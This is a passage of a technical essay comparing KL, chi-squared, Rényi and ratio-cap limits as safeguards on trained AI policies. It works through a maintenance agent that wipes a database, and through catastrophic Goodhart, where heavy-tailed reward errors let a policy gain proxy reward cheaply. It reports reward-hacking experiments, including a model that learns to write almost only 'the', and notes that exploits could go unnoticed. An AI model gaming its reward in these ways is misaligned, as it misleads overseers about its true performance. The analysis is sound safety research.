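The guarantee covers the agent's actions but not mistakes about what those actions lead to. Ganguly and Křetínský apply a KL limit to models of the world rather than to policies. They tested a disaster to which the original model gave zero probability and raised its loss from 50 to 1,000. The entropic value at risk did not change, because no model within a finite KL divergence of the original can give the disaster any probability. For an agent's own actions, a zero in the base policy does offer protection, though language models have few true zeros. A zero in a world model may only mean that the modellers overlooked a possible event, such as a storm in a weather model.

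A KL limit of d nats also restricts how much the probability of any event can change. By Pinsker's inequality, the change is at most √(d/2), or about 0.22 when d is 0.1. If no action can do more than B units of harm, the expected harm rises by at most about 0.22·B. This bound is useful when B is small, but for the database wipe it allows an increase of more than 220,000 units, so the calculation above is much more informative.

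The last guarantee concerns how highly the policy's actions rank. Rank all actions by proxy reward, as a quantilizer does, and define an action's rank fraction as the base policy's total probability of doing at least that well. An action at the edge of the top tenth has a rank fraction of 0.1. Now take −ln(rank fraction), which is 2.3 for that action and 13.8 for one at the edge of the top millionth, and let m be its average over the policy's actions. If the base policy spreads its probability over very many actions, a random draw from it is equally likely to have any rank fraction between 0 and 1, and its own m is 1. For a policy with m above 1,

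m − 1 − ln m ≤ d

This follows from the inequality behind the entropic value at risk. With −ln(rank fraction) in place of the cost, E_β[exp(t·c)] equals 1/(1−t) for any t between 0 and 1, so the inequality becomes

t·m + ln(1−t) ≤ d

Setting t = 1 − 1/m makes the left side as large as possible and gives the bound on m.

At a KL divergence of 0.1 nats, m can rise from 1 to at most about 1.52. The geometric mean of the policy's rank fraction can therefore fall from 0.37 to no lower than about 0.22. Whatever the proxy reward is, a policy this close to the base policy cannot choose from the extreme top of the ranking most of the time. In that limited sense, a small KL divergence does mean that the typical action is only mildly optimized.

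But the average rank says very little about expected harm, because m counts only the logarithm of an action's rarity. Suppose the database wipe has the highest score and the agent's other behaviour consists of very many small actions. The agent that wipes the database on 1.2 percent of jobs then has an m of about

0.0119 × 13.8 + 0.988 × 1 = 1.15

which is well below the maximum of 1.52. The quantilizer with the same KL divergence has an m of 1.10. By average rank the two agents look almost alike, though one does 11,900 units of expected harm per job and the other at most 1.11. Each wipe adds 13.8 to the sum of logarithms and a million units to the harm.

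## Divergences between KL and the ratio cap

A KL limit of 0.1 nats lets the maintenance agent wipe the database on about one job in 84, because even a huge density ratio adds little to the divergence. Other divergences grow faster with the ratio, so limits on them restrict rare actions more tightly.

Most of these measures have a common form. Write r for an action's density ratio, π(a)/β(a), and choose a convex function f (one whose graph never bends downwards) with f(1) = 0. The f-divergence is the base policy's average of f(r):

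D_f(π‖β) = E_β[f(r)]

In *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, Block and Polyanskiy (2023) obtain total variation, KL, chi-squared and the Rényi divergences from different choices of f.

Suppose training makes the one-in-a-million database wipe 10,000 times more likely. The wipe adds 0.005 to total variation, where f(r) is |r − 1|/2; 0.082 to KL divergence, where f(r) is r·ln r − r + 1; and 100 to chi-squared divergence, where f(r) is (r − 1)². A Rényi divergence of order 10 depends on the average of r¹⁰, to which the wipe adds 10³⁴. A ratio cap is the extreme case, where f is zero up to R and infinite above it.

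The earlier proof that two outcomes are enough requires only that f be convex, so the same calculation gives the exact limit on a rare event's probability for every divergence here.

### Total variation and chi-squared

The total variation distance has two equivalent formulas:

TV(π, β) = max over E of |π(E) − β(E)| = ½ Σₐ |π(a) − β(a)|

It follows that π(E) ≤ β(E) + TV(π, β). With a limit of 0.1, the database wipe can go from one in a million to just over 10 percent. A bound on expected cost then requires a maximum cost B that holds for every action, including those the base policy never takes:

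E_π[c] ≤ E_β[c] + B·TV(π, β)

For the wipe this gives 100,001 units per job.

The chi-squared divergence averages the squared change in the density ratio:

χ²(π‖β) = E_β[(r − 1)²]

For a single event the two-outcome calculation gives

π(E) ≤ β(E) + √( χ² · β(E) · (1 − β(E)) )

This bound depends on the square root of the base probability, so making an event a hundred times rarer lowers its maximum probability by a factor of about ten. With the divergence limited to 0.1, the agent can wipe the database on at most about one in 3,150 jobs.

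The bound for a general cost follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the cost under the base policy. Since r averages 1 under the base policy,

E_π[c] − μ = E_β[(r − 1)(c − μ)] ≤ σ·√χ²

so a finite variance is enough. For the wipe, σ is about 1,000 units, and the bound is 317 units per job. A cost with a power-law tail can have a finite variance but never a finite exponential moment, which a KL limit needs. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend a chi-squared penalty over a KL penalty for preventing reward hacking.

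### Rényi divergences

The Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, is

D_α(π‖β) = ln( E_β[r^α] ) / (α − 1)

The KL divergence and the max-divergence are its limits at order 1 and infinite order, and at order 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²).

Its guarantees come from Hölder's inequality, which generalizes Cauchy–Schwarz. For non-negative quantities X and Y, and exponents p and q above 1 with 1/p + 1/q = 1,

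E[XY] ≤ E[X^p]^(1/p) · E[Y^q]^(1/q)

Let X be the density ratio and Y the cost, and set p = α. Then q has to be α/(α − 1). The policy's expected cost is the base policy's average of r·c, so

E_π[c] = E_β[r·c] ≤ E_β[r^α]^(1/α) · E_β[c^(α/(α−1))]^((α−1)/α)

By the definition of D_α, E_β[r^α] equals exp((α − 1)·D_α). Substituting this gives

E_π[c] ≤ ( e^(D_α) · E_β[c^(α/(α−1))] )^((α−1)/α)

For a rare event, let the cost be 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. Its moments all equal β(E), which leaves

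π(E) ≤ ( e^(D_α) · β(E) )^((α−1)/α)

Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, uses this inequality to limit the probability of any set of bad outcomes. At order 10 and 0.1 nats, it allows the database wipe a probability of

(1.105 × 0.000001)^0.9 = 0.0000044

or 4.4 in a million. The exact two-outcome limit is 4.1 in a million.

This bound is useful only if the cost has a finite moment of order α/(α − 1) under the base policy. This is the second moment when α = 2 and the 1.11th moment when α = 10. As α grows, the required moment approaches the mean and the inequality approaches Taylor's bound for the quantilizer. *Composition Theorems for Interactive Differential Privacy* (2022) notes that Hölder's inequality is sharp, so a weaker requirement would not be enough. If the moment is infinite, then for any Rényi limit above zero, some policy within that limit has an infinite expected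 cost.

Limiting the Rényi divergence of any finite order α does not cap the ratio, because the factor by which an event can become likelier grows as its base probability β(E) shrinks, roughly in proportion to β(E)^(−1/α). With a limit of 0.1 nats at order 10, a one-in-a-trillion event can become about 16 times likelier. A KL limit of 0.1 nats lets the same event become 4.7 billion times likelier.

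### Equal numbers are not equal limits

A limit of 0.1 means something different for each measure. Total variation never exceeds 1, while chi-squared divergence can be arbitrarily large. Within the Rényi family, a limit of 0.1 is stricter at a high order than at a low one, because the divergence never decreases as the order increases. Part of the improvement from KL to max-divergence therefore comes from imposing a stricter condition.

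A fairer comparison sets each limit just high enough to admit the same useful policy. Here that policy is a 0.1-quantilizer whose threshold falls between two actions. It has a total variation distance of 0.9 from the base policy, a chi-squared divergence of 9, and a Rényi divergence of 2.3 nats at every order, including the KL and max-divergences. The table gives the highest probability of a database wipe under both sets of limits, and which property of a cost must be finite under the base policy.

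| Measure | Wipe, at a limit of 0.1 | Limit that admits a 0.1-quantilizer | Wipe, at that limit | What must be finite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 10% | 0.9 | 90% | Maximum, over all actions |
| KL | 1.2% | 2.3 nats | 20% | Exponential moment, E_β[exp(t·c)] for some t > 0 |
| Chi-squared | 0.03% | 9 | 0.3% | Variance |
| Rényi, order 10 | 4 in a million | 2.3 nats | 32 in a million | Moment of order 10/9 |
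| Max-divergence | 1.1 in a million | 2.3 nats | 10 in a million | Mean |

A KL limit loose enough to allow a 0.1-quantilizer also allows an agent that wipes the database on one job in five.

### Which actions gain probability

These are worst cases over all policies that meet a limit. A trained policy is optimized for a proxy reward, so it also matters which actions become more likely when that reward is as high as the limit allows.

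*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proves that, under a total variation limit, the best-scoring policy raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for the proxy reward. If a policy raised the probability of any other action, moving a little of that probability to an optimal action would raise the expected reward. The move would not increase the distance from the base policy, because the other action would move back towards its base probability by as much as the optimal one moved away. The original policy therefore could not have been the best. With a limit of 0.1 and a score that counts free disk space, the maintenance agent moves 10 percent of its probability from the lowest-scoring actions to wiping the database. The theorem holds even if the base policy is perfectly trustworthy.

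The other limits spread the gains more widely. Under a KL limit, the density ratio grows exponentially with the score. Under a chi-squared limit, an action's ratio is proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold, and actions below the threshold get no probability. (If the limit is tight enough, no action falls below the threshold.) At Rényi order 10, the ratio is proportional to the ninth root of that distance, so an action twice as far above the threshold has a ratio only 8 percent higher. As the order rises further, the policy approaches the quantilizer, which has one ratio for every action above the threshold and zero for every action below it.

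### A ratio cap with exceptions

Designers who cannot guarantee a ratio cap on every action might settle for one that holds almost all the time. A smooth ratio cap requires, for every event E,

π(E) ≤ R·β(E) + δ

where δ is a small allowance for outcomes that break the cap. For given policies and a given R, the smallest δ that works is

δ = Σₐ max( π(a) − R·β(a), 0 )

Information theorists call this the hockey-stick divergence, after the shape of its graph. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) notes that it equals the total variation distance when R = 1, and that it can be zero for two different distributions when R > 1. It is zero exactly when the ordinary ratio cap holds. The event that requires the largest allowance is the set of all actions whose ratio exceeds R. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) estimates the divergence from samples by estimating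 the density ratio, then counting how often samples from each distribution fall where the estimated ratio is at least R.

If the policy gives a total probability of at most δ to actions with ratios above R, the smooth cap holds. Conversely, under a smooth cap, the policy gives a total probability of at most 2δ to actions with ratios above 2R.

The allowance matters a great deal when harms are large. If no action costs more than B, a smooth cap gives

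E_π[c] ≤ R·E_β[c] + δ·B

With R = 10 and δ = 0.001, the maintenance agent could do 1,010 units of expected harm per job, 1,000 of them from the allowance. To limit the allowance's share to 10 units, δ would have to be 0.00001 or less. If costs have no maximum, a smooth cap gives no bound on expected cost.

A small KL divergence supplies only a very loose smooth cap. If KL(π‖β) is at most d, then for any s above 1 the policy's probability of taking an action whose ratio exceeds e^s is at most

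d / (s − 1)

To see why, take f(r) = r·ln r − r + 1, whose average under the base policy is the KL divergence d. For ratios above 1, f(r)/r = ln r − 1 + 1/r rises with r, so it exceeds s − 1 whenever r exceeds e^s. For those actions, r is therefore less than f(r)/(s − 1). Summing r over those actions, weighted by their base-policy probabilities, gives the policy's probability of taking them, which is therefore at most d/(s − 1). Block and Polyanskiy prove a version for general f-divergences.

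At 0.1 nats, the policy could put up to 7.7 percent of its probability on actions that have become more than 10 times more likely, up to 2.8 percent on actions more than 100 times more likely, and up to 0.8 percent on actions more than a million times more likely. This bound is nearly tight. In the worst case at 0.1 nats, the database wipe becomes 11,916 times more likely. The bound for that ratio is 1.193 percent, and the agent wipes the database on 1.192 percent of jobs.

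The bound falls only with the logarithm of the ratio, so a small allowance δ requires an impractically large cap. With a KL divergence of 0.1 nats, reducing δ to one in a million requires s = 100,001, which means a cap of e^100,001.

Rényi divergences do much better. The event bound implies a smooth cap with any δ we choose and

R = exp( D_α + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1) )

as *Privacy-Preserving Federated Convex Optimization* (2025) derives. With δ at one in a million and a divergence of 0.1 nats, R is about 1.1 million at order 2 but only 5.1 at order 10.

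### The same conditions in differential privacy

Differential privacy uses these conditions to limit how much a published result can reveal about one person. It compares the distribution of results when that person's record is in the dataset with the distribution when it is not. Pure differential privacy with privacy parameter ε requires that no event be more than e^ε times as likely under one distribution as under the other, which means a max-divergence of at most ε in both directions. A quantilizer would not meet this requirement because it gives low-scoring actions zero probability, but Taylor's bound needs a cap in only one direction. Approximate differential privacy adds an allowance δ, which makes it a smooth ratio cap. Mironov's Rényi differential privacy limits the Rényi divergence at a chosen finite order.

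The field had good reason to relax the pure condition, because it rules out one of the most common ways to protect a statistic. That method adds normally distributed noise, and the density ratio between two shifted normal distributions has no maximum. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (Bun and Steinke, 2016) instead limits the Rényi divergence of every order, with a limit proportional to the order. Normal noise meets this limit exactly.

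The same difficulty can arise with an AI agent. Suppose an agent sets a valve, and its settings under the base policy follow a normal distribution. Training then raises the mean by 0.447 standard deviations. The KL divergence is 0.1 nats, the Rényi divergence of order α is 0.1·α nats, and the max-divergence is infinite. Settings in the highest one-millionth of the base distribution become about 8.3 times likelier. The max-divergence gives no bound on that factor, and the KL divergence alone would allow nearly 12,000. The Rényi divergence of order 12 gives a bound of 9.5. For a policy like this one, a Rényi divergence of intermediate order describes the risk far better than the KL divergence or the max-divergence.

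Mironov also explains why a single pair of ε and δ can mislead. With the same two numbers, the allowance may cover gradual losses of privacy that always leave some deniability, or a probability δ of exposing someone's record completely. For an agent, an allowance of one in 10,000 might cover log deletions that have become 12 times likelier under a cap of 10, or database wipes. Privacy researchers usually recommend a δ far below one divided by the number of people in the dataset. A company could similarly set δ far below one divided by the number of jobs it expects to run, though it would still need a limit on the harm from any one job.

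### Coverage

Recent research on language models studies the same tail of the density ratio, but with the opposite concern. Developers want a model to produce good answers often enough for later training to find and reinforce them. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures this with a coverage profile, the probability that an answer drawn from the data the model imitates is at least N times more likely in the data than under the model, so a low value means good coverage. If we treat the data as our policy and the model as our base policy, this is the probability under the policy that the density ratio is at least N.

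Chen and colleagues describe KL divergence as the mean of the log density ratio and the coverage profile as the distribution of that log ratio, which contains more information than the mean. They prove the d/(s − 1) bound and show that it is nearly tight in the worst case.

In one experiment, they trained small transformers to find paths through graphs, with 90 percent of the examples following one rule and 10 percent following the opposite rule. KL divergence fell throughout training, but coverage improved only until the model handled both groups about equally well, then got worse as the model specialized in the larger group. For large N, coverage was a better predictor than KL divergence of whether at least one of N attempts would succeed. When they lengthened the paths in another experiment, the final KL divergence grew in proportion to the length, while coverage stayed about the same.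 KL divergence can therefore overstate the tail of large probability ratios as well as understate it.

The coverage profile is hard to measure in this setting because nobody knows the exact probability of an answer in the data. *TailSFT* (2026) instead uses pass@K, the chance that at least one of K sampled answers is correct. Comparing a trained policy with its base policy is easier because developers can compute the probability of an answer under both.

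*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tested how much a behavior's starting probability matters. When rewards were sparse, a model that had first learned the correct derivation for a problem reached about 85 percent exact matches. The unmodified model stalled near 10 percent because it rarely produced the full derivation, which left training almost nothing to reinforce. The same lack of samples may keep training from amplifying a harmful action that the base policy almost never takes, even where a KL limit would permit it. This protection comes from limited exploration, so it is weaker if the agent learns the harmful action by generalizing from similar, more common ones.

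Training can also make good actions less likely. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study REINFORCE, a simple algorithm on which several current training methods build. They construct a case in which the base model gives the best answer at least one time in six. Training eventually reaches a nearly optimal policy, but it first makes that answer exponentially unlikely, even as the expected reward keeps rising. A KL penalty weak enough to allow a nearly optimal policy does not prevent this, while a strong penalty preserves the answer but keeps the policy far from the optimum. Losing an answer adds little to KL(π‖β). A policy that never gives an answer with a base probability of one in six can have a divergence of only 0.18 nats. A ratio cap would not prevent the loss either, since it limits only increases in probability.

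Huang and colleagues' remedy is to penalize divergence from the most recent policy and repeatedly reset that reference during training. The penalty can then be strong at each stage while the policy keeps improving, but no single stage limits the total distance from the original model. Ratio caps multiply across stages, so ten stages that each at most double an action's probability could together make it 1,024 times as likely. With smooth caps, the allowances also accumulate. Chen and colleagues' chain rule implies that if two successive stages each exceed a ratio of 10 with probability at most one in a million, the combined ratio exceeds 100 with probability at most 11 in a million.

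## What heavy-tailed reward errors add

The limits compared so far bound the harm a policy could do. Training selects policies for their proxy reward, so it also matters how much proxy reward a policy can gain by making a few rare actions far more likely. If the reward error has a light tail, a small KL divergence keeps that gain small. If the error has a heavy tail, the gain can be as large as we like with almost no KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues proved this and named the phenomenon catastrophic Goodhart.

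### Heavy and light tails

The tail function of a quantity X is P(X > x), the probability that X exceeds x. X is heavy-tailed if its tail function falls more slowly than every exponential:

e^(s·x) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every s > 0

A distribution is light-tailed if its tail function falls at least as fast as some exponential. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails, while power-law and lognormal distributions have heavy ones.

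An exponential error with a mean of 1 exceeds 10 about once in 22,000 draws and exceeds 100 about once in 3 × 10^43 draws. A power-law error with P(X > x) = 1/x³ exceeds 10 once in a thousand draws and 100 once in a million. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is extreme, not because both are fairly large.

### High proxy reward for almost no KL divergence

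The theorem applies when the proxy reward U is heavy-tailed under the base policy and has a finite mean. For any target M and any limit d above zero, some policy then has an expected proxy reward above M and a KL divergence below d.

To prove it, we shift the scale so that the base policy's mean proxy reward is zero. We choose a gain c and a high threshold t, and let ε be the base policy's probability of scoring above t. We then construct the new policy by multiplying the probabilities of all actions that score above t by one factor and the probabilities of all other actions by another, so that the new policy scores above t with probability c/t.

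This raises the expected proxy reward by

(c/t − ε) · ( E_β[U | U > t] − E_β[U | U ≤ t] )

The first average in the second bracket exceeds t, and the other is at most zero. The gain is therefore more than c − t·ε. Because U has a finite mean, t·ε goes to zero as t grows, so the gain is at least about c when t is large.

For the KL divergence we need only the two-outcome formula. The term for actions below the threshold is negative, so once t is larger than c,

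KL(π‖β) ≤ (c/t) · ln( (c/t)/ε ) ≤ (c/t) · ln(1/ε)

A heavy tail means that for any s > 0, ε is larger than e^(−s·t) once t is high enough. Then ln(1/ε) is less than s·t, so the KL divergence is less than s·c. Since s can be as small as we like, the divergence goes to zero as t grows, while the gain does not shrink.

The last step also shows why the exponential distribution is the dividing line. For an exponential error with a mean of 1, ln(1/ε) equals t, so this method of gaining c takes a KL divergence of about c nats no matter how high the threshold is. For a normal error, ln(1/ε) grows like t²/2, so the same gain takes more KL divergence as the threshold rises.

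Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models, which generate an answer one token at a time. The new policy reweights whole answers by their score alone, so its KL divergence from the original policy is the same whether computed over answers or over scores.

### A power-law example

Let the true reward be the same for every action, so that only the error varies, and let the error follow the power law P(X > x) = 1/x³ for x ≥ 1. Its mean is 1.5, and the average of all errors above a threshold t is 1.5·t. Take c = 100 and t = 1,000,000. The base policy exceeds that threshold with probability 10^−18, and the new policy does so with probability 100/1,000,000, or one in 10,000. The gain in expected proxy reward is about

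0.0001 × 1,500,000 = 150

and the KL divergence is

0.0001 · ln(10^14) + 0.9999 · ln(0.9999) = 0.0032 − 0.0001 = 0.0031 nats

Raising the threshold makes the same gain cheaper.

| Threshold | Policy's probability of exceeding it | Density ratio above it | Gain in expected proxy reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 10^8 | 150 | 1.75 nats |
| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 10^14 | 150 | 0.0031 nats |
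| 1 billion | 1 in 10 million | 10^20 | 150 | 0.0000045 nats |

If the policy instead exceeds the threshold with probability t^(−0.8), the gain grows without limit as t rises, and the KL divergence still goes to zero.

For an exponential error with a mean of 1, the earlier inequality m − 1 − ln m ≤ d applies, with m as the policy's mean error. At 0.0031 nats, the mean error can rise by at most 0.08, although the error's standard deviation is slightly larger than the power law's (1 versus 0.87).

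A ratio cap rules out every policy in the table. With a cap of 10, the highest possible mean is the average of the largest tenth of the errors. That tenth begins at 10^(1/3), or about 2.15, so its average is 1.5 × 2.15, or about 3.2. Taylor's bound is looser, at 15. A limit on the Rényi divergence of order 2 would also keep the gain finite here, because this power law has a finite variance.

Even a ratio cap fails to bound the expected error if the tail is heavy enough. With P(X > x) = 1/x, the mean error is infinite both under the base policy and over the top tenth. Taylor's bound is R times the base policy's mean error, so it is infinite for every R. In that case, the base policy was already unacceptable when judged by expected error.

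### What happens to the true reward

If the true reward V is light-tailed under the base policy, a KL divergence close to zero keeps V's expected value close to its value under the base policy. Kwa and colleagues therefore conclude that expected proxy reward can go to infinity, with all of the gain coming from error, while expected true reward ends up no higher than before training.

The word "catastrophic" overstates this result, since a policy that does no better than the base policy may be harmless. But the corollary only puts an upper limit on the true reward. If the harms are heavy-tailed too, the expected loss can be arbitrarily large even when the KL divergence is close to zero, as the entropic value at risk already implied.

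### Selecting for a high score

Kwa and colleagues also study a simpler optimizer, which draws from the base policy but keeps only actions whose proxy reward is at least t. This agent is a quantilizer, with q equal to the base policy's probability of scoring at least t. Their results therefore describe how a quantilizer's true reward changes as q gets smaller.

Assume the error and the true reward are independent. An action with true reward v passes the threshold t if its error is at least t − v. With the power-law error and a threshold of 1,000, an action with a true reward of 10 is (1000/990)³, or about 1.03, times as likely to pass as one with a true reward of zero. Selection at that threshold hardly favours actions with higher true reward, and the advantage shrinks as t rises. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true reward's, the expected true reward of the actions that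 pass returns to the base policy's average as t rises.

With an exponential error of mean 1, the better action is e^10 (about 22,000) times as likely to pass, whatever the threshold. With a normal error, this ratio grows with the threshold. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the true reward has no upper limit, the expected true reward goes to infinity as the threshold rises.

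Real measures of quality often have a maximum. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) work out the limits for that case under best-of-n sampling. The true reward approaches its maximum if the error is normal, plateaus between the average and the maximum if the error is exponential-type, and returns to the average if the error is heavy-tailed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) had already found the plateau for a true reward spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a power-law error, they found that the true reward first rises and then falls back, and that the true and measured rewards become negatively correlated among the top candidates.

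El-Mhamdi and Hoang's analysis suggests a rough lower limit on q when the error follows a power law. If ρ is the correlation between proxy and true reward, selecting a fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99, this limit is about 14 percent. Selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. Taylor's bound on harm holds for any q, but a designer who chooses a very small q may accept a weaker bound for no benefit.

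Kwa and colleagues simulated this with best-of-n sampling, which caps the density ratio at n. They drew up to 65,536 candidates and set the true reward's standard deviation to twice the error's when the error's variance was finite. With normal errors, the true reward rose steadily as n grew. With lognormal or Student-t errors (Student-t tails follow a power law), it usually peaked at around 100 to 1,000 candidates and then declined. With Lévy-distributed errors, whose mean is infinite, it never rose noticeably above zero.

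A test can also end before the true reward starts to decline. In simulations by Gui and colleagues with a Student-t error with 30 degrees of freedom, the true reward did not decline up to 512 candidates, even though the error's tail is heavy and the true reward must eventually return to the average.

### A gap in the light-tailed theorem

Kwa and colleagues state a theorem about training with a KL penalty that holds for normal distributions but fails for exponential ones, which also count as light-tailed. According to the theorem, if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the expected true reward of the policy that maximizes E[U] − λ·KL(π‖β) grows without limit as λ falls to zero.

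The proof relies on the best policy having a density ratio proportional to e^(U/λ), which requires the base policy's average of e^(U/λ) to be finite. Suppose the error is exponential with a mean of 1 and the true reward is standard normal. For the error,

E_β[e^(X/λ)] = 1/(1 − 1/λ) when λ > 1

and the average is infinite when λ is 1 or less. At those values the penalized reward has no maximum, so there is no best policy whose true reward could go to infinity.

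When λ is above 1, the best policy's expected true reward is 1/λ and its expected error is λ/(λ − 1). At λ = 1.01 these are 0.99 and 101. Below λ = 1, a policy can raise the penalized reward without limit by increasing the error alone, leaving the true reward at its base level. For the theorem to hold, the tails must be lighter than every exponential. So even an error that passes a test for light tails can account for nearly all the increase in measured reward if the penalty is weak.

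### Tests of real reward models

In 2024 Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 shorter sequences written by Llama 2 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random text and Starling's scores on Llama's text both looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous, with one outlier and a tail heavier than a normal distribution's.

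The very improbable string mentioned earlier came from a direct search for text that Starling would score highly. It scored 2.2377, against an average of 0.3329 for Llama's own text. A policy that spent 13.35 nats to produce it 1 percent of the time would raise its expected reward by

0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329) = 0.019

(The paper gives 0.02571, which does not match its figures.) For the same 13.35 nats, a policy could choose at random from the top 1 in 630,000 of Llama's answers, which would raise the reward far more. The search therefore found no sign of catastrophic Goodhart, though it covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

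More recent evidence also mostly suggests light tails on ordinary text. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined how Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer reward model, scored answers to competition mathematics problems. In all nine additional cases it checked, a normal curve fitted the top 20 percent of scores, although the rest of the distribution was far from normal. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts.

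Estimates of tail shape are easy to get wrong, however. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, estimated the tail index of toxicity scores, which is positive for a power law, zero for an exponential-type tail and negative for a tail with an upper limit. Adding noise to a model's input seemed to raise the index by 0.28 with 2,000 prompts, but the difference was 0.009 with 30,000. Four language models also appeared to have very heavy tails, with indices between 0.9 and 1.2, but only because the scores were probabilities confined between 0 and 1. After a transformation that removed those limits, the indices were between about −0.18 and zero.

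Zhou notes that Kwa and colleagues did not fit the standard model for extreme values or check whether their tail estimates stayed stable as the threshold changed. Methods that act on such estimates could be fragile for the same reason. *Best-of-Tails* (2026), for example, estimates the tail index of the reward and selects answers more cautiously when the tail looks heavy.

A sample of this size would probably miss very rare errors anyway. If one answer in a million had an enormous error, a sample of 16,000 answers would have only a 1.6 percent chance of including one.

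Training can find such answers when random sampling does not. Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model to exploit Skywork-Reward-V2 by feeding it token sequences directly, including sequences that make no sense as text. Under a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and scores from a second reward model rose and then fell. Penalties based on Rényi divergences of order 2 and 4 reduced both effects. The theorem concerns heavy tails under the base policy, but this one appeared under the trained policy. The experiment still shows that a reward model can make extreme errors even when none appear on ordinary answers.

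In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues made the training reward heavy-tailed by raising its magnitude to the sixth, eighth or tenth power. The score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but usually rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10. Some of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty, because they used the same λ throughout and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence.

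Even with firm evidence that reward errors are light-tailed, a small KL divergence would not guarantee safety. In the earlier example with λ = 0.1, a reward error of only 0.94 made a database wipe 12,000 times more likely. Heavy tails remove the limit on how much proxy reward a policy can gain from rare actions, but a policy can do great harm even when that gain is modest.

### Bounded and clipped rewards

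A language model with a limit on answer length can give only finitely many answers, so its reward has a maximum and cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues accept this and call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well up to its maximum.

The possible gain depends heavily on the maximum error. If developers clipped the power-law error at 1,000, by treating every larger value as 1,000, the 0.0031 nats that previously allowed a gain of 150 would allow only about 0.3. Clipping is easy, and researchers who trained agents on Atari games routinely clipped score changes to between −1 and 1.

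But clipping can introduce errors of its own. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits really are heavy-tailed. If developers clip its reward to a fixed range, the agent can get the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one, and the same reward for a large gain as for an enormous one. Capping the average proxy reward instead of each answer's reward causes a different problem. When the reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can get close to that cap with almost no KL divergence, so every nearly optimal policy stays close to the base policy and its true reward hardly improves.

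A limit on the proxy reward does not limit the harm either. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that a proxy without a long upper tail can still have a heavy-tailed error if the true reward has a long tail of disasters that the proxy does not capture. The database wipe is an example. Its score for free disk space may be only slightly above average, but its true reward is minus a million, so the error is about a million. Kwa and colleagues infer light-tailed errors from light-tailed scores and consider exceptions unusual. For an agent that can cause rare disasters, an exception seems quite likely, and testing the scores alone would not detect it.

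### Would training find these policies?

The theorem proves that bad policies with high scores exist, but it doesn't prove that training will produce one. With a heavy-tailed proxy reward, the penalized reward has no maximum for any λ, so many different sequences of policies can increase it without limit. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase both the expected proxy reward and the KL divergence than to drive the divergence to zero. If both increase, the true reward might increase too.

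They are more pessimistic about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed target. A policy might be able to change the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the reward error, and how extreme those exploits are. Making the exploits more extreme adds a lot of proxy reward but very little KL divergence. Once exploits supply most of the reward, the policy can gain more by letting the quality of its ordinary answers fall and using the divergence for exploits instead.

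Kwa and colleagues showed that this can happen in an experiment with Pythia 1B. They treated a reward model's score as the true reward and formed the proxy reward by adding a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. The training software adjusted the penalty to target a KL divergence of 0.5. Partway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" somewhat too often. By the end, it wrote almost nothing but "the", and the proxy reward had passed a billion. Kwa and colleagues designed the error to produce this outcome, and they note that clipping would have prevented it.

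Developers would surely have noticed that failure, since a score of a million stands out when most scores are below 10. In the power-law example, training might never sample such an answer because of the limited exploration discussed earlier. Among a billion answers drawn from the base policy, the highest score would be roughly 1,000, and the chance that any answer scored above a million would be about one in a billion.

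This protection weakens if a system can work out which actions score highly without trying them, or if it practises in an internal simulation that people cannot inspect. The finished policy could then be hard to recognize from its behaviour. When the threshold is a million, it differs noticeably from the base policy in only one answer in 10,000.

### When error and true reward are related

Over-optimization should not occur if errors are independent of the true reward and have tails lighter than any exponential. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed it, and the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested look light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues favor the explanation that the errors depend on the true reward, perhaps because the features that inflate a score also make an answer worse.

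The light-tailed results can fail when the error depends slightly on the true reward. Kwa and colleagues consider a true reward with a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with a variance of 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is right on average at every level of true reward, and no tail is heavy. But because the error has twice the standard deviation of the true reward, almost all the very highest scores come from actions with a true reward between −1 and 1 and a large positive error. The expected true reward therefore goes to zero as the threshold rises.

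Gui and colleagues prove a general version for true rewards with a minimum and a maximum. If the error is normal and its spread varies with the true reward, extreme selection for a high score picks answers at the level of true reward where the error has the widest spread. If that level is low, selecting for a high score does worse than choosing at random. In one of their simulations where selection failed, the proxy still ranked answers with 83 percent accuracy.

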